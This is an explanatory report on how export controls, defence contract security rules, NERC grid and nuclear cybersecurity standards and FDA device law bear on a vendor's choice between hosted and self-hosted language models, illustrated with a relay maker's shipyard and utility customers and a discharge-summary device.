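Friling Law says that weights may fall under export control if they reflect the characteristics or capabilities of a controlled system, and that a dataset built from such a system's specifications may too. This is one firm's reading, in an article that also advertises its services, and no agency has published a ruling that a fine-tuned language model is technical data. A vendor would still be unwise to assume that its weights are not controlled, because it could not undo the disclosure if it shared them with a foreign subsidiary or posted them online. Friling Law also warns that starting from open-source software brings no automatic exemption.

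The vendor has two sensible ways to limit the problem. It can fine-tune with LoRA, treat the small add-on as controlled and go on handling the public weights freely. Or it can skip fine-tuning on technical data, keep the drawings in a searchable store and have the software insert the relevant pages into each prompt. The controlled information then stays in the documents, prompts, answers and logs, where ordinary access controls apply. The second method will probably suit a maintenance assistant better, because a technician needs the exact page.

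A vendor can fine-tune a model on a provider's service under the same conditions as hosted inference. But the provider would then hold, perhaps for years, the training data and weights that may reveal it, so the vendor would need assurances about both.

### What defence contracts add

A company that satisfies the export rules may still break its contract. The main provision, clause 252.204-7012 of the defence acquisition rules (DFARS), requires contractors to report cyber incidents and to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own systems by meeting NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 security requirements.

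A contractor that uses an outside cloud service for CUI must make sure the service meets the Moderate baseline of the government's FedRAMP programme or an equivalent standard. The cloud company must also help with incident reports, preserve evidence and give investigators access after a breach. The clause therefore allows hosted models on these conditions, though many commercial AI services would not meet them.

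*AI and CUI* (2026), by Coalfire Federal, a firm that assesses defence contractors, gives the baseline as FedRAMP Moderate, which people often overstate as the stricter FedRAMP High. To count as equivalent, a service has to meet every Moderate control, pass an assessment by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor and give the contractor the supporting evidence. A SOC 2 report, the security audit that software companies most often offer, is not enough by itself. For ITAR data or contracts that limit access to US persons, Coalfire Federal says the usual answer is GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for government contractors, but it does not say that all CUI has to go there.

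A vendor that runs a model on its own hardware does not need FedRAMP, because it uses no outside cloud service, but its hardware must still meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. If the vendor instead runs an open-weight model on processors rented from a cloud company, FedRAMP applies, even though the vendor chose the model and controls the software. Vendors who assume that using an open-weight model makes them compliant are likely to miss this.

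The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's system for checking that contractors meet these standards. Contractors with CUI generally need Level 2, which requires a self-assessment or an outside assessment, depending on the contract. Phase I began adding self-assessments to new contracts on 10 November 2025. Phase II would have added outside assessments from 10 November 2026. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* gives the official estimate that the outside assessments would affect about 76,000 businesses and cost each one between $104,670 and $117,768.

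On 13 July 2026 the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses) suspended Phase II, as it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). A companion memo told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). During the suspension, the department is relying on self-assessments and some government-led assessments. A vendor that cites CMMC certification as its reason for self-hosting is therefore partly citing a requirement that is on hold.

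But the underlying duties have not changed. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) lists the DFARS clause, the 110 requirements, the cloud standard and incident reporting as still in effect. A contractor that knowingly overstates its compliance also risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

The suspension may end with a different kind of assessment. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses from industry by September, and that over half supported the pause. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants something more dynamic than an assessment at a single point in time. In October the reform task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers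 path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Contractors complain in those responses that officials mark CUI inconsistently, which may help explain why vendors over-comply. A supplier that can't tell which of its documents are CUI has an incentive to treat them all as CUI and keep them all on a machine it controls.

An assessment still covers a model that the vendor hosts itself. Coalfire Federal explains that any asset that processes, stores or transmits CUI is in scope and has to appear in the contractor's inventory, network diagram and security plan. Assessors look at where prompts go, what the model can reach and where its outputs end up. The same checks apply to an inference server in the vendor's own building, its logs and its store of documents. The provider of a suitable hosted service would already have some of the evidence, but a self-hosting vendor has to produce all of it, which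 could be hard for a small company with no security staff.

A self-hosted assistant may still reduce the risk of employees pasting CUI into personal ChatGPT accounts, which Coalfire Federal counts as a spill regardless of who owns the device. Staff have less reason to do that when they have a useful approved tool, but an approved hosted tool would work just as well.

### The 2026 defence act

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) says the framework is meant to deal with poisoned training data, tampering and accidental exposure of data. It covers source code, weights and the methods and data behind a model, and will bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. A vendor that self-hosts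 a model would be deploying, storing and hosting it, so the framework could add to the vendor's duties.

The framework is supposed to extend existing programmes, including CMMC, but section 1513 sets no deadline for putting it into effect. The section required only a plan and a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026. On 1 July Coalfire Federal wrote that the requirements and timelines were still in development, and the Pentagon suspended CMMC's next phase less than two weeks later. Crowell & Moring notes that CMMC itself took years to move from legislation to contracts. The law also requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing down AI. The framework is meant to concentrate on the highly capable systems that most interest attackers, so a small model used to search manuals may not face its strictest requirements.

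Section 1532 affects the choice of model more directly because, according to Coalfire Federal, it prohibits contractors from using certain foreign-developed AI, including AI from DeepSeek and its affiliates, when they perform a Pentagon contract. The firm mentions no exception for models run on the contractor's own machines. A US defence supplier that copied the Bonn hospital's system, which ran DeepSeek-R1 behind a strict firewall, would risk breaking the rule because the firewall does not change who developed the model.

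The ban therefore limits self-hosting more than it limits hosting by American providers. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a supplier that rejects hosted models on compliance grounds may also be unable to use the open model it had planned to run. "Certain foreign-developed AI" evidently covers more than one company, so the supplier should check any other Chinese model before building on it. It should also ask about models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights or trained on DeepSeek's outputs, since a model's name may not show the connection.

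### The relay maker's shipyard contract

The hypothetical relay maker first has to sort its documents by which export rules cover them. The State Department says it limits the Munitions List to items that give a critical military or intelligence advantage or, for weapons, have an inherently military function. A standard relay that the company also sells to utilities probably falls under the EAR, even when installed in a ship. Drawings that show how a warship keeps its power on after battle damage are much more likely to be ITAR technical data. If the company can't tell, it can ask the State Department for a formal ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination, and treat the drawings as ITAR data while it waits.

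Defence contract rules will probably apply to the relay maker whoever runs the shipyard. It is a direct contractor if the yard belongs to the Navy and a subcontractor if the yard is private. CMMC requirements pass down to subcontractors that process, store or transmit CUI (Morgan Lewis, 2026). According to PreVeil's *Is CMMC already in contracts?*, the Navy's ship-systems command invited bids for submarine maintenance in February 2026 from companies able to pass an outside Level 2 assessment every three years. Under the July memo, officers are to remove such terms, but the relay maker would still have to assess itself.

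The four ways of supplying the assistant then compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Shipyard technical data (ITAR) | Shipyard CUI |
|---|---|---|
| Public hosted API | Lawful without a licence only if the data stays in the US and only US persons can reach it, which an ordinary service may not promise | Only if the service meets FedRAMP Moderate or its equivalent |
| Hosted model in an authorised cloud | Lawful if the service guarantees US location and US staff | Lawful at FedRAMP Moderate or above |
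| Closed model on site | Lawful if only US persons can reach the data | The site must meet the contract's security requirements |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Lawful if only US persons can reach the data | As above, and section 1532 rules out some models |

Wherever the model runs, the relay maker should keep the shipyard's documents separate from other customers' documents. If one search index held both the warship drawings and the utilities' manuals, the defence assessment would cover the entire system, and the company would have to bar foreign engineers from a tool they need for civilian customers. With separate installations, only the electricity industry's rules would apply to the utilities' assistant.

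The company should also check the nationality of anyone who can see the shipyard assistant's logs, including outside contractors who maintain the server. If a support engineer abroad logs in to fix a crash and opens a file of recent prompts, that could count as an export.

The shipyard may require more than the law does. Coalfire Federal says that many prime contractors require GCC High, and a yard could also insist that the model run on premises. The relay maker would have to comply or lose the sale. It could ask whether the yard would accept an authorised cloud instead, because the yard can waive its own requirements but not a federal rule.

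## Do electricity and nuclear security rules forbid hosted models?

The security rules for the North American grid do not mention AI models or the cloud. A utility can comply with them while using a hosted model for some jobs, such as answering a technician's questions. No rule prohibits using one for other jobs, such as operating a circuit breaker, but the utility could hardly produce the evidence its auditors would require. Whether "NERC compliance" is a valid reason for a vendor to self-host therefore depends on what its product does.

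### How the grid standards reach a vendor

The rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. NERC develops them with the industry, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and regional bodies audit utilities against them. A utility must sort its BES Cyber Systems into high, medium and low impact according to the facilities they serve. For example, Folkerth notes that a control centre for power plants moves up to medium impact when the generation it controls crosses 1,500 megawatts. The heaviest requirements apply only to high- and medium-impact systems.

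Nobody audits the relay maker under these standards, which affect it mainly through CIP-013, the supply-chain standard. CIP-013 requires a utility to have a plan to manage the security risks of what it buys for its high- and medium-impact systems. The plan must cover how the vendor reports security incidents, coordinates its response with the utility and discloses known vulnerabilities. It must also cover how the utility learns when a vendor's employee should no longer have access, checks that software and patches are genuine, and controls the vendor's remote connections.

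None of this concerns where a vendor runs its AI. CIP-013 audits also don't cover the actual terms of a contract, so a clause that bans hosted models is the utility's own decision, and the vendor can try to negotiate it. Utilities do have reason to take the standard seriously, because Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that NERC's audit priorities for 2027 keep the same supply-chain requirements as in 2026.

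### Grid information in the cloud

Faulhefer (2026) writes in *BCSI in the Cloud*, a post for the security company ThreatSpire, that BCSI covers records such as network diagrams, firewall rules and address lists, but not a device's model number on its own. The formal protections cover only high- and medium-impact systems, so a utility with only low-impact systems can generally put the same kinds of documents in a cloud service.

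Until 2024, the wording of CIP-004 unintentionally kept BCSI out of the cloud. The standard controlled access to the places where a utility stored the information, so anyone who could walk past a server counted as having access, even if the data on it was encrypted. Tom Alrich explains in Energy Central's *Here's what I think the three "BCSI requirements" mean* that if a provider held information for ten utilities, most people who worked in its data centres would have needed a background check and training from each one.

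Two revised standards, CIP-004-7 and CIP-011-3, removed the obstacle on 1 January 2024. A person now counts as having access only if they can both obtain the information and use it. An employee who can copy an encrypted file but has no key therefore does not have access.

A utility that uses a cloud service must still show auditors that it protects its BCSI. Under CIP-011-3, it must identify this information, keep it confidential and prevent anyone from recovering it from disks that the provider reuses or discards. Under CIP-004-7, it must authorise access based on need and check at least every 15 months that each person still needs it. When someone leaves or changes jobs, the utility must end their access by the end of the next day.

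NERC's *Usage of Cloud Solutions for BES Cyber System Information (BCSI)* (2023) gives examples of suitable evidence of compliance. An industry committee wrote the guidance and NERC endorsed it, but it does not bind auditors. If the provider holds the encryption keys, the utility can set up alerts for unauthorised use of them. If the utility keeps the keys on its own premises, it can offer the service contract and a diagram showing that the keys are not in the cloud with the data. If the provider will not hand over its staff lists and authorisation records, the utility can submit an outside audit, such as a FedRAMP or SOC 2 Type 2 report, to show that the provider follows its authorisation process. In an article for Energy Central, Alrich doubts that cloud providers will supply any compliance evidence beyond their latest audit reports, which would make this last option important.

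### When a model has to read it

The 2024 changes work better for storing BCSI in the cloud than for using it there. In NERC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Meeting* (2024), the team working on cloud standards noted that the changes had "not fully solved" the use of BCSI in off-premises systems, because the provider's software needs access to the information to do its work. A language model, for example, cannot answer a question about a diagram that stays encrypted.

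On the day the revised standards took effect, Alrich described in Energy Central's *NERC CIP* how this could become a compliance problem. He had heard that some auditors were worried about hosted software that cannot decrypt data itself. A provider employee would have to hold the keys while feeding in the data, and the utility would have to authorise that employee by name. As far as he knew, no provider had agreed to supply the records this would require.

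The worry seems misplaced for most modern services, because CIP-004-7 concerns access by individuals. Software routinely fetches a key, decrypts a request in memory, processes it and encrypts the answer without anyone looking at the request or the answer.

The evidence a utility needs for a hosted model therefore depends on which of the provider's staff could read a prompt. If none can, NERC's guidance suggests proving it with diagrams, access logs and contract terms. If staff can have access only for a limited time and with the utility's approval, perhaps to repair a crash, the utility should keep a record of each session. Standing access requires more evidence, and employees who can open any prompt flagged by a misuse filter would probably count as having standing access.

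The guidance is more lenient about employees whom the provider authorises for its own purposes, such as maintenance. A utility may cover them in its general information-protection programme instead of putting each one through the CIP-004 checks. Faulhefer is stricter and thinks a provider that can decrypt the data probably has access in practice. A cautious utility would follow the stricter reading and ask for zero data retention, which leaves little for an employee to open. But the provider then cannot check past traffic for misuse.

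Much depends on the terms the provider will accept. Alrich suggests that a utility could name a few of the provider's employees in advance for emergencies, or agree on criteria that the provider's managers would apply. In Energy Central's *What will the "Cloud CIP" standards protect?*, he expects software companies that specialise in an industry to be far more accommodating than the big cloud platforms. As one of those specialists, the relay maker could promise its customers the records, but it would need the model's provider to supply some of them, and a small company has little leverage over a large AI laboratory.

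These duties still apply after a switch to an open-weight model. NERC's guidance defines the cloud as off-premises servers reached over the internet, and an application's supplier can count as a cloud service provider. If the relay maker ran the assistant in its own building for several utilities, each utility would have to account for the relay maker's administrators, just as it would for Microsoft's or OpenAI's. The utility would probably find this easier, since the relay maker has fewer administrators and wants the sale. If the model ran at the utility, there would be no outside host, but a support engineer who could read the diagrams would still need authorisation.

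In his December 2025 article for Energy Central, Alrich wrote that utilities with high- or medium-impact systems had put little or no BCSI in the cloud, apart from what they used in one popular software product. He blamed a lack of useful guidance. He had not heard of any utility being cited for violating the new requirements, but this is only mildly reassuring because so few utilities have put BCSI in the cloud.

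Auditors may now look harder at BCSI and cloud security. Ampyx Cyber reports that NERC's 2027 priorities include a separate subsection on them, which will probably make compliance officers more careful. Even EPC Group, a consultancy that sells deployments of Microsoft's hosted assistant Copilot, advises utilities to block BCSI from Copilot or limit its use to staff authorised under CIP-004.

### Grid systems in the cloud

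Hosting a system that operates the grid is far harder. In a July 2025 comparison for Energy Central, Alrich counted ten requirements and parts of requirements that apply when hosted software uses BCSI, and more than 100 that apply to a BES Cyber System in the cloud. He thinks using BCSI in hosted software is quite possible today, but running a high- or medium-impact system in the cloud is still close to impossible.

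The standards are hard to meet in the cloud because they focus on individual devices, not because of the number of requirements, which utilities already meet on their own premises. CIP-007, for example, requires a utility to track security patches device by device. In the cloud, one system might occupy 100 servers in several data centres and move between them every minute. The utility would have to identify every server that had run any part of the system at any time during a three-year audit period. It would also have to show a physical and an electronic perimeter around machines that it cannot locate. Alrich doubts that any cloud company could produce this evidence.

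Alrich's imagined case of the security monitoring software resembles a real one. In Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, he recounts that around 2017 an auditor made a large utility stop using a popular cloud service that monitored its systems for intruders. The utility replaced it with an on-site product that could not draw on live threat reports from around the world. The auditor told Alrich that the decision "broke his heart" because he thought the utility's control centres would be less safe. This is one second-hand story, but the relay maker could plausibly face the same problem. If it added a feature to its assistant that watched logins to a substation's network, an auditor might treat the assistant as an access-monitoring system and ask for the same evidence.

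Low-impact systems are again an exception. A few utilities already run low-impact control centres in the cloud, and Alrich sees no compliance problem with that, because the utility can produce all the necessary documents itself.

### Advising an operator and operating equipment

The boundary between information and operation depends on the 15-minute test in the definition of a BES Cyber System. Alrich reasons that hosted software can harm the grid within 15 minutes only if it connects directly to something like a relay. By his account, cloud software that sends a command to the relay is a BES Cyber System, but the same software is an ordinary hosted application if it only advises an operator to send the command.

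The definition does not mention direct connections, although requiring one would favor the relay maker. Operators often have only minutes to respond to a disturbance, and following a wrong recommendation could have the same result as a wrong command. In his later article on cloud access, Alrich also counts a connection to a voltage sensor, which would seem to cover an assistant that reads live measurements but cannot act on them. So an auditor could reasonably treat a control-room adviser as part of the grid's operating equipment.

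The relay maker's possible uses then sort as follows, for customers with high- or medium-impact systems.

| Use | Grid rules that apply | Can the model be hosted? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting manuals from the company's own documents | None directly, though customers' CIP-013 plans cover disclosure of known vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Answering technicians' questions from diagrams and settings | CIP-011-3 and CIP-004-7, because the assistant reads BCSI | Yes, if the provider supplies the evidence |
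| Advising a control room | The same two standards, or the full set if bad advice could harm the grid within 15 minutes | Possibly for planning, doubtful for live decisions |
| Changing settings or operating breakers | The full set for BES Cyber Systems | Not forbidden, but practically impossible to evidence |

The maintenance assistant belongs in the second row, but changes after the sale could move it to another. Keirsten Brager, in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, points out that a vendor may switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or that a model update may alter the recommendation an operator sees. Either change may bypass the utility's change process under CIP-010, the configuration management standard. The relay maker should therefore tell its customers before the assistant gains a live data feed or any power to act, wherever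 the model runs.

The rules favour self-hosting for models that act on equipment, because a utility can document a server in its own substation. But a self-hosted agent with perfect patch records could still open the wrong breaker. In February 2026 Alrich argued on Energy Central that nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure that a fault in it is gone for good, so an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid. His objection applies just as much to a model on the utility's own server.

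### The proposed CIP-100 series

NERC's drafting team first tried to fit the cloud into the existing standards and add one new standard for it. By August 2025 it had decided this required too many changes, and it began a parallel set, the CIP-100 series. A utility would choose between the old and new standards for each system, although Folkerth says any system with a cloud component must use the new series. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a white paper from a compliance-training company, gives the example of a utility that keeps its main control system under the old standards and puts a cloud-hosted archive of operating data under the new ones.

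The new requirements replace rules about devices with security objectives. One might require a utility to authorise, control and monitor access without prescribing how. The utility would describe its methods in a security plan for the system, including which tasks fall to the cloud provider. A senior manager or delegate would review the plan at least every 15 months. The 15-minute test would remain, but it would cover services as well as systems, wherever they run. A hosted control-room adviser could then be regulated as a service, and a utility would have a realistic chance of documenting it.

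Self-hosting would keep some advantage even under rules written to allow the cloud, because evidence of compliance would still be a problem. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), expects more uncertainty about how to interpret the requirements and more dependence on records that a provider holds. It suggests that utilities may need contract terms on audits, logs, incident reports, subcontractors and notice of changes. If the relay maker used a hosted model, it would have to get matching terms from the model's provider.

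As of December 2026, the series is still a proposal, and utilities have no duties under it. Drafts of four standards, on identifying systems, governance, system protection and supply chains, were open for informal comment from 8 July to 21 August. The team had aimed for an initial ballot in September, but it does not appear to have taken place yet. On 27 August, *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation for the regional body Texas RE, listed only the informal comment period, and on 25 November Faulhefer was still calling the series "proposed".

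After a successful vote, the standards would need FERC's approval, and utilities would probably get time to prepare. According to Morgan Lewis, the goal is to complete the project by the end of 2027. Alrich estimated in July 2025 that cloud standards would take effect in three to six years. The relay maker can design its product so that a hosted model could replace a local one later, but it cannot rely on these drafts to sell to utilities today.

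Eleven revised CIP standards, including a new version of CIP-013, do have a firm date of 1 July 2028, and ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) confirms that utilities may adopt them early. But these standards deal with virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several software-defined computers, and are separate from the cloud project.

### Foreign equipment and foreign models

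A new order on grid equipment may affect which open-weight model a vendor can use. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), signed on 26 August, lets the Energy Secretary block purchases of certain foreign-produced equipment, including protective relays. The Secretary can do this only when the equipment, or critical software or a digital service associated with it, comes from a supplier under the control or jurisdiction of a covered country, and the Secretary finds that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable security risk. Covered countries include those under a US arms embargo, such as China.

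The order doesn't mention AI models, and it applies only to equipment made outside the United States. If the relay maker built its relays abroad and bundled them with an assistant running a Chinese open-weight model, the Secretary might treat the model as associated software. Running the model on the utility's own server would not change that, because the order concerns who developed or supplied the software. A separate assistant for American-made relays seems to fall outside the order, but Stoel Rives' *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* lists the treatment of equipment assembled in the United States as unresolved. The Energy Department has until 24 December 2026 to publish any rules it needs to carry out the order.

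### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates cybersecurity at US nuclear plants, and the CIP standards exempt systems that a plant protects under the NRC's rule, 10 CFR 73.54. The rule requires "high assurance" that a plant has protected the computers and networks used for its safety, security and emergency functions. The industry calls these computers and networks critical digital assets.

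Plants apply the rule through security plans that the NRC approves. The rule does not require complete isolation, but these plans usually put the most important assets behind one-way devices that only let data out, or disconnect them from outside networks. A hosted model cannot help run such an asset, because its answers could not get in. A self-hosted model could help only if it ran inside the boundary, where the plant would have to protect it as strictly as the equipment around it.

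Diablo Canyon's assistant reportedly runs on site to keep sensitive internal documents at the plant. Section 73.54 does not by itself explain that choice, because a tool that searches documents does not have to connect to any critical digital asset. Separate rules on nuclear security information may also restrict where some of the sensitive documents can go.

Another rule, the Energy Department's 10 CFR Part 810, controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance for foreign nuclear activities, such as help designing or running a reactor. Sharing the technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, much as it does under ITAR. A general authorisation covers exports to many friendly countries, but exports to others, including China and Russia, need specific approval. A vendor can therefore use a hosted model for reactor technology only if it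 knows where the servers are and who can read the prompts.

The relay maker's standard manuals probably fall outside Part 810, because the same relay works in any substation. A drawing that shows how its relays protect a reactor's coolant pumps might be covered, so the company should ask the plant before loading it into the assistant.

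## Do medical device rules favour a model the manufacturer controls?

Medical device rules in the United States and the European Union allow a manufacturer to build a product on a hosted model, but they hold the manufacturer responsible for the finished product. The provider can change or retire the model, sometimes without notice. The pressure to self-host therefore comes mainly from change control (the procedures for assessing, testing and approving changes) and much less from where the data goes. Health privacy law separately limits who may handle patient records, but a manufacturer that meets all its conditions could still have a change-control problem when the provider updates the model.

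Device law also binds the vendor directly, unlike the grid standards, so a manufacturer cannot negotiate these duties away with its customers.

### What the regulator clears

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. There are exceptions for administrative software and for some tools whose advice a clinician can check independently. Most devices of moderate risk that need FDA review go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. A device with no such predecessor can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

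Whichever route it takes, the manufacturer submits evidence about a particular design. If the device is built on a language model, the design includes the prompts, the documents the software searches, the filters and the settings that control how much the answers vary, as well as the weights.

A manufacturer with a 510(k) clearance needs a new one before it releases a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that majorly changes the intended use. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets that test and records its reasons, but an FDA inspector can later dispute the decision. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, manufacturers usually need a new submission for a change that could introduce a new cause of serious harm, but not for a fix that only restores the cleared performance. Replacing a language model can alter every answer the device gives,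 so a manufacturer would struggle to call it a minor change without a lot of testing.

A predetermined change control plan avoids some of this by letting the FDA approve certain changes in advance. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The agency reviews the plan as part of a marketing submission, and the manufacturer can then make each listed change without a new one, as long as it follows the plan. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies to start on the plan while still designing the product.

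These plans suit older kinds of AI well. A manufacturer might plan to retrain an X-ray classifier on images from new scanners and release the result only if its accuracy on a fixed test stays above a set figure. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that changes to generative systems are harder to specify in advance. A manufacturer that plans to replace a model with its successor can't describe the successor before it exists. It could specify the tests that any replacement must pass, but the FDA might find that too vague.

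### A discharge-summary device loses its model

Suppose a company sells software that reads a hospital patient's record, drafts the discharge summary, and recommends medication changes and a date for the next appointment. The recommendations make the software much more likely to count as a medical device. If it only drafted text for a doctor to sign, it might not be one.

Even the summarising could do harm. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, gives the example of software that summarises a consultation and adds a diagnosis nobody discussed. A false diagnosis may be harder to catch in a discharge summary, because the family doctor who reads it was not at the hospital.

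The company has clearance for a device that uses a hosted model. In its tests, reviewers found a dangerous error in 0.5% of summaries. The provider now announces that it will retire the model in six months.

The change is easy to detect in this case because the provider has given notice. The company has to choose a successor, adapt its prompts, repeat its tests and look for new kinds of error. A model that scores higher on general benchmarks may still do worse at this task, perhaps by writing longer summaries that make a change of dose easy to miss. If the approved plan covers the replacement and the new model passes, the company can release it. Otherwise, it probably needs a new 510(k). The FDA aims to decide on these within 90 days, but doesn't count the time it spends waiting for the manufacturer's answers. Three months of testing would use up the rest of the notice period, so hospitals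 would lose the tool if the clearance came late.

An unannounced change is harder to handle. The provider might keep the model's name but adjust its weights, add a filter or store the weights at lower precision to save money. The company would find out only by testing. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says its author, whose firm sells FDA submission services, asked the agency in October 2024 whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch such changes.

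Nightly tests would probably catch large changes quickly and small ones slowly. If the company tests 200 different past cases each night, it should expect about one dangerous error a night at the original error rate of 0.5%, and about two if the rate doubles to 1%. But chance alone would produce two or more errors on roughly a quarter of nights at the original rate, so one bad night is weak evidence of a change. After two weeks and 2,800 cases, the company would expect 14 errors at the original rate and 28 at the doubled rate. Chance would produce 28 or more errors at the original rate less than one time in a thousand, but by then the device would have been writing worse summaries for real patients for two weeks.

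Doctors could not read 200 test summaries every night, so the company would probably use a second language model to grade them and have doctors check a sample. If the grader were also a hosted model, its provider could change it too, and the company might think the device had got worse when the grading had only become stricter.

Even after the company confirms the problem, it cannot restore the old model itself. It can ask the provider to do so, warn hospitals, suspend the device or switch to a backup that it has already tested and, if necessary, had cleared.

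If the company had instead pinned a self-hosted open-weight model, the retirement would not have affected it. An unannounced change to the weights would be almost impossible to miss, because the company can check the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file does. The company could choose when to move to a newer model, but it would then have to do the same testing and perhaps make the same submission.

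Even if the manufacturer pins the model's weights, other parts of the device can change. A new version of the inference server or the processor's driver can slightly alter the model's answers, and a hospital's IT department might install one without telling the manufacturer. The manufacturer would therefore have to lock those components or specify them exactly. It would still need to monitor performance, because the patients and the format of their records will change even if the software stays the same.

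### A pinned hosted version

A contract with the provider could solve much of this without self-hosting. Hall Render suggests companies check their contractual and technical controls for versions, update notices, audit rights, incident response and contingency planning. Innolitics tells manufacturers to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes now.

A good contract for the discharge-summary company would fix the exact weights and the filters around them. It would also guarantee a year's notice before the model is retired, rather than six months, and a period when both the old and new versions are available. During that overlap, the company could use "shadow deployment", in which the new model runs on live cases but nobody acts on its answers. A planned replacement would then be nearly as manageable as it is with self-hosted weights.

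Some differences would remain. The manufacturer could not check a hash, so it would have to trust the provider and keep running its tests. Providers also have good reasons to reserve the right to change filters quickly when they discover misuse. A contract could compensate the manufacturer if the provider withdrew the model in an emergency, but it could not keep the device running. Hospitals often keep equipment for ten years, far longer than providers have usually kept a model version available. A large manufacturer might be able to negotiate an exception, but a start-up probably could not.

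The manufacturer could also run open weights on machines rented from a cloud company. Patient data would then go to the cloud, but the manufacturer would control the version almost as fully as on its own hardware, so device law gives it no reason to prefer a server in the hospital.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA took up these problems in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. According to *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's page on the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, so vendors should not cite it as a requirement. It also does not set out what evidence the FDA will expect in future submissions or address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt the ideas in it.

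The agency wants manufacturers to test the finished device as they intend to deploy it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", as Innolitics quotes the paper. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies adapt to many uses. A model therefore gets no automatic credit for a good reputation and no automatic penalty because anyone can download it. A manufacturer also cannot rely on the model developer's test results after an update.

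A device would need more evidence the more strongly it directs or takes action and the more harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on adjusting a patient's insulin would need a lot of evidence even though it is only information, and the discharge-summary device's medication advice would probably need a similar amount. Manufacturers would first run benchmarks in areas such as clinical knowledge, drug dosing, resistance to hidden instructions and consistency across repeated runs. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, which could mean reviewing past patients' records or, for some devices, running a prospective clinical study. After an update, a manufacturer could rerun the benchmarks and compare the scores with the originals.

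In question 24 of the paper's 26, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes that a third-party model developer makes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the range of approaches the agency is considering for changes in general, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

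If the FDA required prior authorisation for significant model changes, manufacturers could not in practice rely on a hosted model that its provider can alter overnight. They would need either their own copy of the weights or a contract that let them veto changes. If the FDA required only internal records of those changes, manufacturers would have much more room to use hosted models.

It is unclear whether existing quality rules favour a model the manufacturer controls. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the rules require new verification after release when a device's design changes, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. She thinks the FDA may need to update the rules and may need new legal powers to carry out its ideas for post-release controls.

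The FDA also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model's developer, or a company that hosts it, would give the agency confidential information about the model, and device manufacturers could refer to the file with the holder's permission. The file might cover the architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients and commitments to give notice of updates. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that the FDA already does something similar for drugs, where the maker of a gel capsule can disclose its ingredients to the agency without revealing them to the drug company.

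Such a file would not clear the model for any use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe. Another weakness is that the FDA would see the confidential information, but the manufacturer, which has to analyse the risks, might not. In Question 25, the agency asks how to make the files useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks developers might file to attract medical customers. That incentive is probably weaker for a developer that gives its weights away, so master files could help hosted closed models more than self-hosted open ones.

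The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on the views of device manufacturers and foundation model providers. The Chamber wants the FDA to test how well a device does specific tasks, not its general "competency". It also warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories would encourage manufacturers to design around them. Task-specific tests would suit the discharge-summary company because it could define in advance what a replacement model had to do.

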